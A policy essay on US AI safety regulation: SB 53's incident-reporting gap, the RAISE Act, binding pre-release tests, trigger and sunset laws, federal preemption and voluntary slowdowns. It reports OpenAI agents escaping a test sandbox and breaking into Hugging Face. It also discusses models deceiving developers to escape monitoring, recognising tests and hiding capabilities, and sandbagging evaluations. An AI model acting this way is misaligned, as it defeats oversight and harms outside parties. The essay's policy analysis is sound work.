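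SB 53 did badly in its first serious test. It did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reported. In most cases an incident counts only if someone is hurt or if a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

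The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected it, OpenAI disclosed it and METR investigated it. California's law was meant to produce evidence, but it did not entitle the state to a report on the most informative incident of the law's first year. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its legislators had copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word that March. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, so a gap like this can spread to other states before anyone notices it.

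California may well fix it. OpenAI itself asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Starting in January 2027, state officials must also recommend each year whether to change which models and developers SB 53 covers. But the definitions they must review don't include the definition of an incident. Meanwhile, California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. The attorney general called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

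Even when a company has to report, the state may be unable to tell whether it has done so honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments narrowed which employees count as protected whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a company could choose to pay it rather than report. Illinois has gone further and passed the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

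Others think SB 53 works because it asks for so little. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for avoiding rigid technical requirements and approval before release, though it doubts the definition of a "frontier" model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the law a critical first step but want more capacity to evaluate models and better information on serious incidents. (One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state's original report and now works at Anthropic.)

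New York's experience suggests that even a disclosure law can be premature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. She said it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final version to 27 March 2026, nine months before the law takes effect. The rewrite caused little disruption because no company had to comply yet.

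### From disclosure to binding tests

Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst risks. When Anthropic wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models in its voluntary safety policy, he says, the ones that hardly mattered were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks were not on the list.

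He changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was good enough at finding software weaknesses to threaten banks and infrastructure. He now wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

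The government could block or reverse a release if tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may one day need stricter rules, as nuclear materials do, but thinks it is too soon to write them.

This is roughly what the theory of option value recommends. Amodei kept the choice open, learned something and now wants to act on it. But he learned by doing, from building a more capable model, so a society that had only waited might not have found out. He also worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

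The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that tests before release come too late because a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, dangerous abilities may appear only after release, and thieves could steal a model its developer had decided not to release. It proposes that governments define systems that nobody may build. The paper was written before Amodei's essay, but its argument applies to his plan. The attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test, supports part of that argument, though Amodei's plan does include security standards and incident reports that might help before release.

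People who share the Reason Foundation's view would object to requiring approval before release, which they think SB 53 was right to avoid. The proposed compute threshold could also go out of date, as the EU's has.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals, which it promised substantial money to promote. It already employs people to test its models, so compulsory tests would burden it less than they would a new rival. But the proposals include a power that could stop Anthropic from selling its best model, and a lobbyist concerned only with profit would probably not ask for that.

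### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a conditional rule now that takes effect only when a stated event occurs or AI reaches a stated capability. The rule costs companies little until then, and it saves the legislature years of drafting once the danger appears. For example, a law could require outside tests of all AI agents once one of them has caused a specified amount of damage.

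Leicht thinks such rules are elegant in theory but work badly in practice. If an expert panel decides when the condition is met, companies can't predict what the law will require. If a set of tests decides, developers can train a model to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while still scoring normally on other tests.

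Sandbagging is a real problem, but a trigger doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose it goes off by mistake in 10% of cases where the risk is slight and fails to go off in 30% of cases where the risk is serious. With the earlier numbers and a 15% chance of serious risk, the expected cost is

0.85 × 0.1 × 60 + 0.15 × 0.3 × 220 = 15 units.

If evidence will settle the question, waiting costs 33 units and acting now costs 51. A trigger that missed 80% of serious cases would still do slightly better than waiting, at 31.5 units. This assumes legislators keep watching for danger themselves. If they relied on the trigger and stopped looking, a missed case could cost more than it would have without the law.

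Triggers work best when somebody independent already measures the condition. Since 1970, American states have paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment passes a set level. Employers can't easily fake that figure, and officials collect it for other reasons. No comparable statistic exists for dangerous AI capabilities. Reported incidents might serve as one, but they would trigger the rule only after some harm had occurred, and the incident at Hugging Face would not have been recorded under SB 53.

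Leicht's other objection is that voters give legislators little credit for a law that does nothing for years, so few will bother to pass one. Thirteen US states did pass abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which it did in 2022. But a large movement had organised around that ruling for decades, and everyone would know when it was overturned. AI trigger laws don't yet have a comparable movement behind them or a trigger that is as easy to recognise. EU legislators have already chosen fixed dates over a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

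### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so a bad rule can lapse without a majority voting to repeal it. When a bad rule is more likely to be removed, it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence, as the threshold formula showed.

In practice, legislators often renew temporary laws with little scrutiny. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. A few months after that date, it made fourteen of them permanent. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974 and kept versions of it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it about sixteen times before making it permanent in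 2015. Some of these laws may have deserved to last, but it seems unlikely that Congress reassessed the research credit each time it extended it.

Expiry dates can increase lobbying. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks suit politicians and lobbyists because each renewal gives them another occasion to trade money for attention. An AI company that wanted to weaken a safety rule would get the same opportunity each time the rule came up for renewal. Popular laws also sometimes expire, as the US ban on certain assault weapons did in 2004, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it.

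Reviews seem to work better when someone is assigned to do them. Since 1977, Texas has set most of its state agencies to expire about every twelve years unless legislators renew them, and a permanent staff examines each agency beforehand. By the state's own count, it has abolished about forty agencies outright. These are all well-known cases, so they don't show how often renewals generally go through without scrutiny.

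Legislators could give an expiry date only to the parts of an AI law that are likely to become outdated. For example, a compute threshold could lapse after two years unless officials confirmed or replaced it, while the duty to report incidents stayed in force. The EU's compute threshold has no such deadline.

### Freezing state laws

Some opponents of early regulation want to prevent legislatures from passing it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses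 adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a more convincing case at a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. A small business may leave a state rather than work out how to comply.

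A ten-year moratorium on state AI rules reduces the harm from bad ones, but it undermines the best argument for waiting, which is that states can learn more before they act. Under a moratorium, they couldn't act on what they learned. Most recent forecasts also put powerful AI less than ten years away. Leicht opposed the moratorium because governments might need to act urgently at any point. A moratorium would also stop states from testing rules on a small scale, such as by requiring audits to see whether they work.

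Since the Senate vote, President Trump's administration has tried to restrain the states without new legislation. In an executive order of December 2025, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC denies that the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

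Federal pressure can work even where federal legal power is doubtful. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican AI bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Congress has considered shorter and narrower preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, more than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", said Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on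 developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

By early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and were due to take control in January 2027. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

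A federal minimum that lets states pass stricter laws would reduce the harm from acting too late, because states could still respond to new dangers. It would do less for companies that want one set of rules, since the stricter states could still differ from one another. When a state law differs from the federal one, someone would also have to decide which is stricter, and a court could take years to do so.

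### Slowing down to buy time

Developers could slow down if society needs more time to prepare. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). The company is continuing its smaller-scale research but, as an experiment, will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable AI.

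The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) gives a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. A small figure is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its announcement doesn't bind its rivals. It would take more than 400 such delays to gain enough time for a three-year reform.

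The delay may still be worthwhile. Its main benefit could come from what Anthropic's engineers do in those six weeks to secure the next model, though it is too early to know how much they will achieve. The public loses very little, only a few days of whatever benefits AI brings. Most of the loss falls on Anthropic, which gives up part of its lead, so a company under more financial pressure might not adopt the delay, or might drop it when a rival caught up.

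A joint slowdown would allow more time to prepare. KTVU reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the legislators who wrote the laws in California, New York and Illinois asked leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, with outsiders to verify compliance. They presented it as a supplement to government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology. Such a pact could fail if a company refused to sign or trained a model in secret, and competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. A regulator could avoid the antitrust problem by setting an adaptive speed limit for all developers, but it would need to know how far each had advanced. Quarterly reports on internal models might provide some of that information.

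### Reform without new law

Professions, schools and companies can start changing what people do without waiting for a legislature. The main doubt is whether this has any effect.

Written codes of ethics seem to do very little on their own. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about ethical choices at work. Telling some of them to consider the code made no detectable difference to their answers. Unlike doctors, programmers don't need a licence that they could lose for breaking their profession's code, so a code for AI engineers would probably need support from employers to have much effect.

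There is some evidence that teaching ethics can change behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and attended one 50-minute discussion. The researchers then checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. This is a modest change in one easily measured habit, and the students had no employer who profited from their buying meat. But the researchers measured behaviour, while most studies of ethics teaching measure only students' opinions.

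Changing a routine can have much larger effects, as long as people take it seriously. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced a surgical safety checklist, which requires the team to stop and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the drop. When Ontario later pressed its hospitals to adopt checklists, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of the hospitals and found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but a nurse can tick a box without doing the check.

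The two results are a reason against turning a good habit into a legal duty at once. A hospital worried about doctors' dependence on AI could have them write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's. If it first tries the routine in one willing ward and corrects it, other hospitals will have a tested routine worth copying. If a ministry ordered every hospital to do this next month, doctors might keep perfect records without thinking any more carefully.

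Public deliberation can influence AI systems directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the results and compared it with one trained on principles written by its own staff. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. The process didn't involve a legislature or require the participants to become wiser first. But Anthropic decided how to use the principles, and it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the guidelines for Claude 3, which it released in 2024.
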